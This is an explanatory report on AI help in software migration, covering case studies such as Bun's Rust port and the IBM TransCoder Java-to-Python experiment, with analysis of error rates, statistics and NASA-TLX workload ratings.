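# AI Suggestions in Software Migration: Work Process, Code Quality and Perceived Effort

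## What software migration involves and how AI help is measured

Software migration is the work of moving existing code to a new programming language, language version, library or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. For example, after a company moves its payroll system to a newer version of Java, everyone should still receive the same pay. Programmers can spend years on a migration that users never notice. AI models now draft much of the replacement code, so programmers increasingly read, test and repair code instead of writing it themselves. Researchers can test how many errors remain and whether programmers' own sense of time and effort matches the record, though some of the usual methods work badly.

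Organisations migrate software when keeping the old version becomes expensive or risky. M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai (2024), in *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration*, list security holes, ageing libraries and the lack of newer features as reasons for leaving Java 8. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, describe how Google's advertising business stored user and campaign identifiers as 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.1 billion and then turn negative. The identifiers were nearing that limit, which could have caused outages, and they appeared in tens of thousands of places in the code. Hardware changes also force migrations, since whole families of processors have gone out of use. Other teams migrate to reduce bugs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that Bun, a popular tool for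 running JavaScript, suffered from crashes and memory leaks of a kind that the Rust compiler largely prevents.

### Translations, upgrades and platform changes

Code translation means rewriting a program in another language, as Sumner did in May 2026 when he moved Bun from Zig to Rust with the help of AI. Translation can introduce bugs when code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, code inside an `assert` check runs in every build, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` and any code inside it are left out of the release build that users get. One such check in Bun contained the call that registered a file for live reloading. After the translation, that call no longer ran in release builds, so reloading broke for some projects, though it still worked in debug builds.

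A version upgrade stays within one language. M and colleagues studied the move from Java 8 to Java 17. One small change in that move involves an annotation (a label that programmers attach to code) used in testing web applications. Newer versions no longer support its `secure` setting, so the lines that use it have to change. Libraries also need newer versions, which may bring further changes.

In a platform change, the programming language can stay the same while the hardware changes. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google made its server software run on Arm processors as well as on the older x86 design. For example, engineers replaced the number type `long double`, which differs between the two, with one that is the same on both. Christopher and colleagues used an AI model to sort 38,156 commits (recorded changes to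 the codebase) into categories. They found that 84% adjusted build or configuration files and about 1% changed the program code itself, although Google's engineers had expected a huge rewriting job.

That last figure is a reason to be careful with the word "migration", because results from one kind of migration may not carry over to another. A model that rewrites functions well presumably helps a lot with translating a program, but much less with correcting thousands of configuration files.

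### The old program as the specification

Most programming starts from somebody's description of what they want, and much of the work is finding out what they meant. In a migration, the old program already shows most of what the new one should do. A programmer can give both versions the same input and compare their outputs.

In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using AI to translate part of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. He ran 52,898 tests from a standard suite and 12,461 of the project's own, and found no regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). He also ran both versions side by side while browsing the web and compared their output.

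Still, a comparison covers only the cases that somebody thought to run. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests, with over a million individual checks, could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. The Rust version passed all of them on every platform before Sumner merged it, but users and developers then found 19 regressions, which the team has since fixed. heise's *AI Porting* also reported criticism that the project had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's figures show no tests skipped or deleted, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism, since someone can weaken a test without deleting it.

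Many real codebases have few or no tests, so programmers have to compare the two versions by reading the code. Christopher and colleagues count a migration as complete when the new version matches the old one in performance, security and stability as well as output. A faithful copy can also reproduce the old program's mistakes. Bun's translation carried over an off-by-one error in a list, and a new size limit elsewhere in the Rust code then made it possible for real projects to trigger it.

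### From drafts to agents

In this report, an AI suggestion is any code that a model generates and a person can accept, edit or reject. It may be one line or a change across a whole codebase.

Early research on AI-assisted migration studied programmers who received a complete but unreliable translation of a program into a new language and had to decide what to do with it. In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) gave engineers drafts from TransCoder, a model that translates between C++, Java and Python. It translated correctly 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the languages and the number of attempts allowed. Evaluations of TransCoder counted a success if any one of 25 outputs passed the tests, but an engineer without tests would have to read all 25 to find the correct one.

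In everyday programming the suggestion inside the editor became the common form. As the programmer types, a model proposes how the line or passage might continue. Nikolov and colleagues explain that this was the first use of large language models that Google deployed to its programmers, partly because they already knew autocomplete. Google's engineers accepted 38% of the suggestions, and those accounted for 67% of code characters, where the share is

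$$\frac{\text{accepted AI characters}}{\text{accepted AI characters} + \text{manually typed characters}}.$$

This formula measures typing. An engineer may accept a long suggestion in a second and then spend ten minutes finding out that it is wrong, but the formula doesn't count those ten minutes. For migrations, Google aimed instead to save at least half the time spent on the whole job, including finding the places to change, reviewing the changes and releasing them.

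A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs code and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a task done. Amazon Q Code Transformation, which M and colleagues studied, was an early coding agent for migration. A developer uploads a whole codebase, and the tool changes the code and its libraries, tries to build the result, and tries to fix any errors. The developer then gets a list of changed lines to approve or reject. Two years later, Sumner used Anthropic's Claude on a very different scale to translate Bun, which had 535,496 lines of Zig. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. The translation took 11 days.

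The usual measure for agents is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. In METR's original measurements that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the gains continue on tasks with checkable answers, while the models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. Migration mostly has checkable answers, because the old program supplies them. Since agents have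 improved so quickly, an experiment from 2022 is poor evidence about how good AI drafts are today, but it can still be decent evidence about what people do with a draft they can't fully trust.

### What studies measure

Studies of AI help record some mixture of working time, errors, people's ratings of their own work, and their ratings of effort.

Working time is a meaningful measure of AI help only alongside the quality of what people produced. Weisz and colleagues therefore gave everyone 30 minutes per task, which pretesting had shown was too little time to finish, and compared the resulting code. They measured the error rate (errors divided by source lines of code) and the proportion of correct methods (the share of a program's named units of behaviour that pass their tests without further changes).

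Ratings take less work to collect, because a researcher can ask programmers how well they did, or how good the AI's code was, without checking the files. But a programmer who missed an error won't account for it in the rating.

For effort, the standard instrument is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, as a paper questionnaire. It has since spread from aircraft cockpits to hospitals, control rooms and classrooms, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) recounts. After finishing a task, people rate it on six dimensions:

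| Dimension | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required |
| Physical demand | How much bodily exertion it required |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt |
| Performance | How successful they think they were |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt |

The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) separates what the task imposes on the person (mental, physical and temporal demand) from how the person interacted with the task (performance, effort and frustration). The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high score means that people thought they had done badly.

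The full procedure combines the ratings into one workload score. The six dimensions form 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the dimension that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a dimension becomes its weight $w_i$, and with $r_i$ as its rating the score is

$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i.$$

For AI-assisted programming, the separate dimensions are often more useful than the overall score. A draft translation could save someone a lot of typing but annoy them with its mistakes, and the overall score might then show no change. Weisz and colleagues dropped physical demand, which hardly varies between two tasks at the same keyboard.

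NASA-TLX measures perceived effort, meaning how hard a person says the work was. The clock may show something else.

### The comparison nobody observed

NASA-TLX has a major advantage over many survey questions about AI because people use it to rate a task they have just done. To answer "How long would this have taken without AI?", they have to estimate the time for work they never did, perhaps from memories of similar jobs or from how tiring this one felt. Even an honest, experienced programmer can get this estimate badly wrong, and nothing in the course of the work will correct it.

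Kling's port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in roughly two weeks, and he writes that it would have taken him "multiple months" by hand, which is a guess. AI made the work a little over four times as fast if "multiple" means two, and thirteen times as fast if it means six. Sumner estimates that Bun's translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. He knows the codebase as well as anyone, but he also works for Anthropic, which makes the model he used. He adds that the team would never have done the translation by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs one at a time. In that case AI made possible a project that would not otherwise have existed, so the three years of engineering work can't be counted as time saved, though the project may be worth more or less than that.

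Large companies face the same difficulty. For completed migrations, Google estimated the savings mostly from historical data. For some still under way, expert engineers estimated the savings on a set of AI-made changes, and the company extrapolated from their estimates. Historical data is the better basis because it comes from work people actually did, although the earlier tasks may have been easier or harder than the later ones.

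Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up work by recording how long people take to do comparable tasks with and without it. The difference in recorded time is the measured speedup. The perceived speedup is the one people forecast or report. The difference between the two speedups is the perception gap, and people can either overestimate or underestimate how much time AI saves.

Such a comparison can be within-subjects or between-subjects. In a within-subjects design, each person works under every condition. For example, all 32 engineers in the experiment by Weisz and colleagues translated one program with AI drafts and another without. In a between-subjects design, different people work under different conditions. M and colleagues showed some of their 11 developers a migration that built successfully and the others one that failed. This allows a comparison of reactions to success and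 failure, but not of work with and without AI.

In random assignment, chance decides which condition each participant gets, or in which order, so any other differences between the groups are random. Order matters in a within-subjects design because people improve with practice. Weisz and colleagues therefore had half of their participants start with the AI drafts and the other half start without them.

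Chance always affects results to some degree, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The range can be very wide. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to locate the model's limit.

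## An experiment in translating Java to Python: errors with and without AI

Weisz and colleagues wanted to know whether programmers benefit from a draft translation that contains many mistakes. Their engineers produced clearly better code with AI drafts than without them. But the unedited AI drafts were also better, on average, than the code the engineers wrote alone, so it is much less clear how much the engineers contributed.

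### The task and the drafts

All 32 participants worked at IBM, most of them as software engineers, architects or researchers. The researchers screened 182 people, found 55 who qualified, and took the first 32. To qualify, people needed more than a year's familiarity with both Java and Python, and had to have written Python within the past year and Java within the past five. Only eight had translated code at work in the past year.

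Each participant translated two data structures from Java to Python, one with AI drafts and one without. One was a trie, which stores words as a tree of letters so that words with the same beginning share a branch. The other was a priority queue, which returns its most important item first. The Java versions had 93 and 83 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments. Most of their methods work independently, so a participant who ran out of time could still have a partly working program.

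The trie was also designed to use a Java feature that Python lacks, which lets two methods share a name if they take different inputs. It had two methods named `delete` and two named `enumerate`, so participants had to merge each pair into one method or rename one of the two.

The researchers told participants beforehand that the 30 minutes for each task wouldn't be enough to finish it. Participants could search the web and run their code. They had to translate the documentation as well as the code, and decide how to divide their time between translating and testing. For the AI task, half of them received one draft and half received five, and in each half some got better drafts and some got worse ones. With the order of the tasks and the choice of data structure, this made 16 combinations, with two people in each.

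The drafts came from TransCoder, a model that Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues trained to translate single functions (*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, 2020). It translated 35.0% of Java functions correctly into Python on the first attempt, and 68.7% in at least one of 25 attempts. It could not translate whole classes (groups of methods that share data), so Weisz and colleagues ran it on one method at a time and tidied the results by hand, for instance by adding the word `self`, which a Python method uses to refer to its own object. To get worse drafts, they made the model skip its most likely choices for each next piece of code.

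Better models replaced TransCoder long ago. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, TransCoder-ST, on translating Java methods into Python. It got 69.2% right, against 91.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model. DeepSeek's model translated only 30.9% of whole Java classes correctly, but it isn't one of the strongest models. *TREAT* (2025), a comparison of code models, found that the leading ones already translated between Python and Java almost perfectly on established tests. Agents have since translated entire programs, such as Bun. The size of the benefit that Weisz and colleagues measured is therefore mostly of historical interest, but their experiment is still useful because it shows how people work with a faulty draft when they have half an hour to repair it.

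### Counting the errors

To find the errors, the researchers repaired every translation themselves, changing as little as possible, until it passed their tests. They did this for the 20 AI drafts and the 64 files that participants produced. Each place they had to change marked an error, and two of the authors sorted the errors into six types:

| Error type | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
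| Translation error (TE) | A statement with the wrong logic, such as `size` where the Java has `size - 1` |
| Language error (LE) | Leftover Java, such as `null` where Python needs `None` |
| Spurious error (SE) | Code with no counterpart in the original |
| Code omission error (COE) | A missing or incomplete method |
| Documentation omission error (DOE) | A missing description of a class or method |
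| Correctness error (CE) | A method that fails its tests without further changes |

Some of TransCoder's spurious code was bizarre. One draft of the trie searched the computer's folders for a particular kind of Python file, which has nothing to do with storing words.

The error rate counts only the first five types (SLOC stands for source lines of code):

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{N_{TE} + N_{LE} + N_{SE} + N_{COE} + N_{DOE}}{\text{SLOC}}$$

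Correctness errors stay out of this sum, since a method usually fails because of some other error on the list. They go into the proportion of correct methods (PCM) instead:

$$\text{PCM} = \frac{N_{\text{methods}} - N_{CE}}{N_{\text{methods}}}$$

For example, one draft of the priority queue had 9 errors in 57 lines, an error rate of .16 per line. In one draft of the trie, 7 of the 12 methods (58.3%) passed their tests.

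A draft can have a lower error rate than another but a smaller share of working methods. The priority queue draft had the lowest error rate of all 20, but only 4 of its 9 methods worked. The trie draft had the highest error rate, .60, or about 42 errors in 70 lines, yet a larger share of its methods worked. A method fails its tests whether it contains one error or ten, so errors concentrated in a few methods lower the PCM less than the same number spread across many. The trie also has four one-line methods, which are hard to get wrong.

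The error rate also depends on how much of the program participants translate, not just on how many mistakes they make in what they write, which matters because nobody has time to finish the task. A method that a participant never wrote counts as one code omission, plus a documentation omission if the description is missing too, but it adds no lines to the denominator. Someone who translates 20 lines perfectly but leaves out six methods with their descriptions has 12 errors in 20 lines, a rate of .60, while someone who makes 12 errors in a complete file of 60 lines has a rate of .20.

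### What changed with AI

Participants' error rate fell by half when they had AI drafts, and more of their methods worked. The table also gives the quality of the drafts before anyone edited them:

| | Error rate | Correct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | .63 | 31.4% |
| Participants with AI | .31 | 50.9% |
| – with worse drafts | .40 | 47.4% |
| – with better drafts | .22 | 54.4% |
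| Unedited drafts | .37 | 47.1% |
| – worse drafts | .47 | 42.5% |
| – better drafts | .27 | 51.7% |

The difference between working with and without AI is unlikely to be due to chance on either measure. Practice alone doesn't explain it either, because although the error rate fell from .55 on participants' first task to .38 on their second, the design and the statistical analysis both allowed for that improvement. The AI drafts also made participants' results vary less. The standard deviation of the proportion of correct methods was 29 percentage points without AI and 16 with it.

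Weisz and colleagues give the proportion of correct methods without AI as 31.4% in their results table but 34.1% in the text, probably because somebody swapped two digits. The averages they report for first and second tasks fit 34.1% better. Their headline claim of a 62.1% increase in correct methods with AI is based on 31.4%. With 34.1%, the increase would be about 49%, which is still large.

A more serious reason for caution about the halved error rate is that the total number of errors fell by only about a fifth, from 946 to 763 across all 64 translations. Much of the difference is presumably because people who started from a nearly complete draft ended up with longer files, which lowers the rate even if the number of errors stays the same. The longer files are still a benefit, since a migration needs the whole program.

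The kinds of errors changed even more than the number. Weisz and colleagues report each type as a share of the total, and the approximate counts below follow from those shares:

| Error type | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11.8% (112) | 36.8% (281) |
| Language | 35.0% (331) | 23.7% (181) |
| Spurious | 2.5% (24) | 8.4% (64) |
| Code omission | 10.2% (96) | 2.2% (17) |
| Documentation omission | 18.9% (179) | 7.1% (54) |
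| Correctness | 21.6% (204) | 21.8% (166) |

People working without AI left out parts of the original and didn't remove all the Java syntax. Some pasted the Java code into their Python file and converted it piece by piece, but missed some instances of `null` and some curly brackets. With AI, omissions fell by about three quarters, because the AI's drafts contained every method and nearly all of the documentation. Although there were fewer errors in total, there were two and a half times as many translation errors.

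Weisz and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to express the program's intended behaviour in Python when they wrote the code themselves. That may be part of the explanation, but people also can't make translation errors in methods they don't write. The errors that remained were harder to notice than a missing method, which anyone running the program will discover as soon as something calls it. A wrong loop condition, for example, can go unnoticed until an input exposes it. Fan and colleagues found the same sort of error in newer systems. In one of their examples, a model had put an assignment outside a loop instead of inside it, and the code compiled but gave wrong answers.

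Better drafts led to a lower error rate, .22 compared with .40 for people who had the worse ones. The proportion of correct methods differed by seven percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group of this size.

The number of drafts made no detectable difference. People with one draft finished with an error rate of .32 and 50.2% of methods correct, and people with five had 51.6% correct. The results table gives the five-draft group's error rate as .50, but this must be a misprint for .30, since the average for everyone with AI was .31. Without ready-made tests to identify the best of the five drafts, participants had to spend some of their 30 minutes comparing them.

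### Whether people improved on the drafts

Whether people and AI are "better together", the question in the experiment's title, depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases in which people with AI do better than people alone, and "human-AI synergy" only for those in which the combination also does better than the AI alone. The IBM engineers did better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to establish, because the average AI draft already had a lower error rate (.37 against .63) and a higher share of correct methods (47.1% against 31.4%) than the average participant working alone. Even the drafts that the researchers had deliberately made worse did better than unaided people on both measures.

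The time limit explains much of this result. With a whole afternoon instead of half an hour, most of these engineers would presumably have finished both programs without AI, whereas more time would not have improved an unedited draft. The comparison shows that TransCoder was ahead of a typical engineer after 30 minutes, but not that it was better at translating code.

How participants used the drafts is more informative. Weisz and colleagues compared each participant's final code with the AI drafts that participant had received. Participants had improved on the AI if their final error rate was lower than that of their best draft, and had made the code worse if it was higher than that of their worst draft. The test for improvement was stricter for participants with five drafts, because they had to beat the best of the five.

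By this standard, 17 of the 32 participants improved on the drafts, lowering the error rate by .11 on average. Six ended up within the range of their drafts, and nine raised the error rate, by .04 on average. The 17 make up 53%, although the paper's conclusion gives 59%, which would be 19 people. One of the nine had deleted the draft's documentation, which the instructions required, so not all of the increase came from the code itself.

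Over the whole group, the net improvement in the error rate is about .045 (95% confidence interval .008 to .08), or roughly three fewer errors in an average draft of 62 lines. The gain is probably real, but it is small for half an hour of a professional's time.

The proportion of correct methods didn't improve. The estimated difference was close to zero, with a confidence interval from 7 points worse to 7 points better, or less than one of the trie's 12 methods in either direction. This is easiest to check for the people who received a single draft, because we know which draft they started from. Their drafts had an average error rate of about .38, with 51% of methods correct, and their finished code had an error rate of .32, with 50.2% correct. So they removed some errors, but they didn't get more methods to work. This may be only because a method with three errors still fails after someone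 has fixed two of them. With another half hour, the same people might have fixed the third. Weisz and colleagues found no type of error that the successful participants had concentrated on.

Similar results are common outside programming. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and asked people to choose between fixed options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. The second figure is based on only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments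 did not measure the AI alone. Weisz and colleagues deserve credit for publishing that baseline, since it makes their own result look less impressive.

The averages in the 2024 analysis obscure a difference that matters for code translation. People working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they improved from 55% to 69% with the AI's help, but this was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, which fits what happened at IBM quite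 well.

### Who managed to improve the drafts

The researchers looked for anything that distinguished the 17 people who improved on their drafts from the 15 who didn't. They tested the quality and number of drafts, the order of the tasks, the data structure, and how often and how recently each person had used Python. Only how recently they had used Python was statistically significant. People who had written Python within the past month were more likely to improve a draft than people who had last written it earlier in the year.

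Weisz and colleagues write that participants who had recently used Python were "15.3 times more likely" to improve their drafts, which overstates the effect. The figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of the people without recent practice had improved their drafts, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 15.3 gives a chance of about 79%, which is about four times as likely. The odds ratio is itself uncertain because it comes from a model with six predictors and only 32 people. The direction is believable, because someone who has just been writing Python will recognise a wrong line more quickly. But recent Python use wasn't randomly assigned, and those who had it may have been stronger programmers in other ways. Another likely reason for poor results is that many participants never ran their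 code, though they were free to, and running it would have exposed many of the errors.

Two participants gave up on the task without AI. One stopped after 17 minutes with no code written, and the other after 13 minutes with five lines. Both said they didn't know Python well enough, although they had passed the screening. The researchers left these two attempts out of the comparison of work with and without AI. They had little choice for the error rate, which can't be calculated for an attempt with no lines of code. Leaving the attempts out makes AI look slightly less helpful than it was. If neither participant had written a working method, including them would have lowered the proportion of correct methods without AI by about two percentage points.

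With a draft to start from, both of them improved on it and finished the session. One read it carefully and corrected the errors, and the other began by writing tests. This is slightly at odds with the finding about recent Python use. Perhaps programmers who can't yet write a language from memory can still repair code in it if they check it methodically, but two people are far too few to be sure.

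## The same experiment: how the work changed and how hard it felt

The IBM engineers said that using AI to translate code changed their work from mostly writing code to mostly reading and correcting it. They also said that AI made the work easier and faster, but they rated the tasks about equally demanding with and without it.

Weisz and colleagues watched the participants' screens over a video call and asked them to think aloud as they worked. After each task, participants filled in a survey, and at the end they compared the two tasks in their own words.

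### From writing to checking

Without AI, participants had the Java program and an empty Python file. With AI, they also had one or five drafts, and everyone spent a large part of the 30 minutes reading them. Many wondered aloud why the AI had translated a statement the way it did, especially when they would have done it differently. One participant compared working without AI to starting a new project and working with it to "fixing legacy buggy code", while another described working with AI as proofreading.

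Some participants spent so long reading that they had little time left to write tests or compare the draft with the Java code. This may be one reason nearly half the participants failed to improve on their drafts. Weisz and colleagues don't report how long participants spent reading, so it's hard to say how much the reading time mattered.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) did time this kind of checking, in a later study of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that proposes code in the editor. Programmers spent an average of 3.3 seconds verifying suggestions, or 15.2 seconds when the researchers included checks made after accepting them. People often accept code first and decide later whether it is right. Some IBM participants did this on a larger scale, pasting a whole draft into their file and then going through it line by line.

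The change also occurs with tools other than TransCoder and in work other than translation. One of the 20 programmers observed in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) also felt more like a reviewer than a programmer, and was glad of it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of the developers said they spent less time writing code. On average, they reported saving time on all of the six development tasks except reviewing.

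### Whole drafts and single methods

Participants used the drafts in two main ways. Some chose one complete draft, copied it into their own file and corrected it. One of them, who had five drafts, read each carefully before choosing, then worked down the file from the top, checking every line against the Java code. When the fix for an error wasn't obvious, this participant looked at the same passage in the other drafts and sometimes copied one of those versions instead.

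Others built up their translation one method at a time, often from several drafts. One participant looked through the five versions of a method, quickly picked one, pasted it in and tested it before moving on to the next method. This participant cheerfully admitted to being lazy and saw no need to redo the AI's work if it was good.

People who copied methods from several drafts sometimes left out code or documentation that the drafts contained, which is one reason omissions still occurred with AI. People who adopted a whole draft got all the methods at once, but they also got all the draft's errors and had to find them. Weisz and colleagues don't report how many people took each approach or which led to better code.

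Migration tools now offer a similar choice. *MigMate* (2026) describes an editor extension that replaces one Python library with another and shows the proposed changes for approval. In a trial with eight people, nearly all of them students, four applied all the changes at once, three went file by file and one approved each change separately. The researchers didn't check whether the migrated code was correct, so this trial can't show which way of approving changes is better either.

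### Reading the Java less

A draft can make it easier to compare the new program with the old one, but it can also make the comparison seem unnecessary. One participant found that the draft followed the structure of the Java so closely that comparing them method by method was trivial. Another, however, looked at the AI's code much more than at the Java, and a third said that without AI they had to understand the Java first, whereas with AI they could go straight to running the Python and fixing whatever failed.

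Starting with the Python is a reasonable way to save time if the tests are good, but the participants had only the tests they wrote themselves. A program can run without errors and still behave differently from the original. If the draft has `size` where the Java has `size - 1`, the draft is still valid code, and someone who reads only the Python may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

One participant was sure that AI had helped with the task but unsure whether it had helped them understand the code. This is only one person's impression, since the experiment didn't test understanding. But it's a sensible worry for a migration, because somebody will have to maintain the new program.

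Of the 32 participants, 22 said the drafts taught them something new about Python, though nine of the 22 said they learned only "a little". Participants mentioned syntax they had forgotten and unfamiliar library functions. This knowledge is useful, but someone can pick it up without understanding how the program they are translating works.

### How demanding the tasks felt

After each task, participants rated it on five of the NASA-TLX dimensions, using scales from 1 to 20. Four of these allow a comparison of work with and without AI:

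| Dimension | Without AI | With AI | Reduction with AI (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.6 | 12.2 | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) |
| Temporal demand | 12.2 | 11.0 | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) |
| Effort | 12.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 (−0.6 to 3.0) |
| Frustration | 8.6 | 7.0 | 1.6 (−1.1 to 4.3) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in temporal demand, or how rushed people felt, comes closest, with *p* = .06. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

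Weisz and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for these ratings, but their test statistics allow a rough calculation. They report a value *F* for each comparison, and when there are only two conditions, the square root of *F* is the difference *d* divided by its standard error. With a sample of this size, the interval is therefore about

$$d \pm 2.05 \times \frac{d}{\sqrt{F}}.$$

For frustration, *d* is 1.6 and *F* is 1.5, so the interval runs from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of about 4, which would be nearly half the frustration people reported without AI. The results therefore don't show that AI made no difference to how the work felt. They make a large drop in mental demand unlikely, but an experiment with about 30 people could easily have missed a moderate improvement in the other ratings. All four averages moved in AI's favour, but this is weak evidence of a real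 benefit because the same people gave all four ratings.

Two participants gave up on the task when working without AI, and one of them said on stopping that it was frustrating. If Weisz and colleagues left those two attempts out of the ratings as well as the error figures, the comparison probably makes working without AI look less frustrating than it was.

The questionnaire can also miss real changes. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed its use in human-computer interaction research in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, and their own experiment found little evidence that it was sensitive to differences that matter in that field. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that students reading code with AI reacted 11.2% more slowly to a vibration, a sign of greater mental load, but their NASA-TLX ratings didn't change significantly. *The Impact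 of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of 39 studies, found mixed results on AI and mental load, and only six of the studies used NASA-TLX.

### Whether people felt more successful

The fifth dimension was performance. Weisz and colleagues reversed the usual scale, so a high score meant people thought they had succeeded. The average score was 9.9 without AI and 10.5 with it.

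The researchers didn't test the difference in how successful participants felt because their statistical model had a singular fit. This often means that the data contain too little information to estimate everything in the model, here including how much people differ from one another in their ratings. The researchers still concluded that participants didn't feel more successful with AI, even though their code was better. But their average rating was slightly higher with AI, and without a test it's hard to say whether this was more than chance.

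If the researchers are right, participants underrated the improvement in their results, since the share of correct methods rose from about a third to about half. But they may have understood the question differently in the two tasks. The question was how successful "you" were, and someone who starts with a nearly complete draft may not count the AI's share of the work as their own success. They may also expect more of themselves because finishing seems possible.

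### Why the direct questions gave a different answer

The survey after the AI task also asked directly how the drafts had affected the work. On scales from −3 to +3, participants said that the drafts had made it easier (an average of +1.34), faster (+1.34) and of better quality (+0.72). All three averages are clearly above zero, but opinions varied. The ratings for ease are so spread out that at least one participant must have said the drafts made the task harder.

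These answers are compatible with the workload ratings because the two sets of questions measure different things. With NASA-TLX, people rate how demanding each task was separately. It is hard to decide whether half an hour of programming deserves a 12 or an 11 for mental demand, and harder still to use the scale in exactly the same way for a second task later in the session. For the direct questions, people only have to say whether the drafts helped.

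*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes a similar effect from research on consumer choices, where people's preferences between products can reverse when they see the products side by side instead of one at a time. The usual explanation is that some qualities are easy to judge alone, while others are hard to judge without a comparison. Mental demand may well be hard to judge alone, although nobody tested this on the IBM participants.

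The time limit probably matters more. Participants had 30 minutes and more work than they could finish, so anyone who saved effort on one method could spend it on the next. Participants could therefore get more done with AI suggestions, end up just as tired as without them, and still be right to say that the suggestions helped.

Nobody could finish early, so "faster" could only mean getting more done. The experiment didn't measure time saved, so it can't show whether participants overestimated or underestimated it. Weisz and colleagues suspect that some of the perceived saving wasn't real, since people also had to find and fix the AI's mistakes. But participants with AI produced more complete programs in the same half hour, so they had some reason to feel faster.

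The direct questions also have problems. Participants answered them immediately after the AI task, which half of them did first. These people hadn't yet tried the translation without AI, so they had to compare the AI task with one they could only imagine. Few could have relied on recent experience of translating code at work either. Weisz and colleagues don't report whether the people who had already worked without AI answered differently.

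The wording also names the drafts as the cause of any change, which makes it easy to credit them. The researchers had told participants twice at the start that the study was about whether the AI support was helpful. Although they added "or not", some participants may still have wanted to be kind about a tool that their colleagues were testing. This would be a reason to discount the averages somewhat, but probably not to dismiss them, since participants also gave specific reasons why the drafts helped, such as having less to type and less Python to look up.

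### The cost of choosing between five drafts

The averages for work with AI combine two quite different experiences. People who received five drafts found the task more frustrating and more mentally demanding than people who received one:

| | Everyone, without AI | With one draft | With five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.6 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Frustration | 8.6 | 4.94 | 9.06 |

The differences between one and five drafts are statistically significant for mental demand (*p* = .02) and frustration (*p* < .01). Compared with working without AI, one draft seems to have made the task less mentally demanding, and five drafts slightly more demanding. If so, mental demand hardly changed overall partly because a decrease for one half of the participants cancelled out an increase for the other half.

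This reading needs some caution. Weisz and colleagues don't report the ratings without AI separately for each group, and with 16 people in each, one group may have contained more people who give high ratings. They also compared several dimensions by both the number and the quality of drafts, and with more comparisons, one is more likely to look significant by chance. The result for frustration is the better supported of the two.

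Participants' comments support this. Nine of the 16 people with five drafts said they had too many, while only three of the 16 with one draft wanted more. One person said that AI made the work faster but that comparing all the options was stressful. Another kept losing track of files in the editor. Despite the extra reading, people with five drafts made about as many errors per line in their finished code as people with one.

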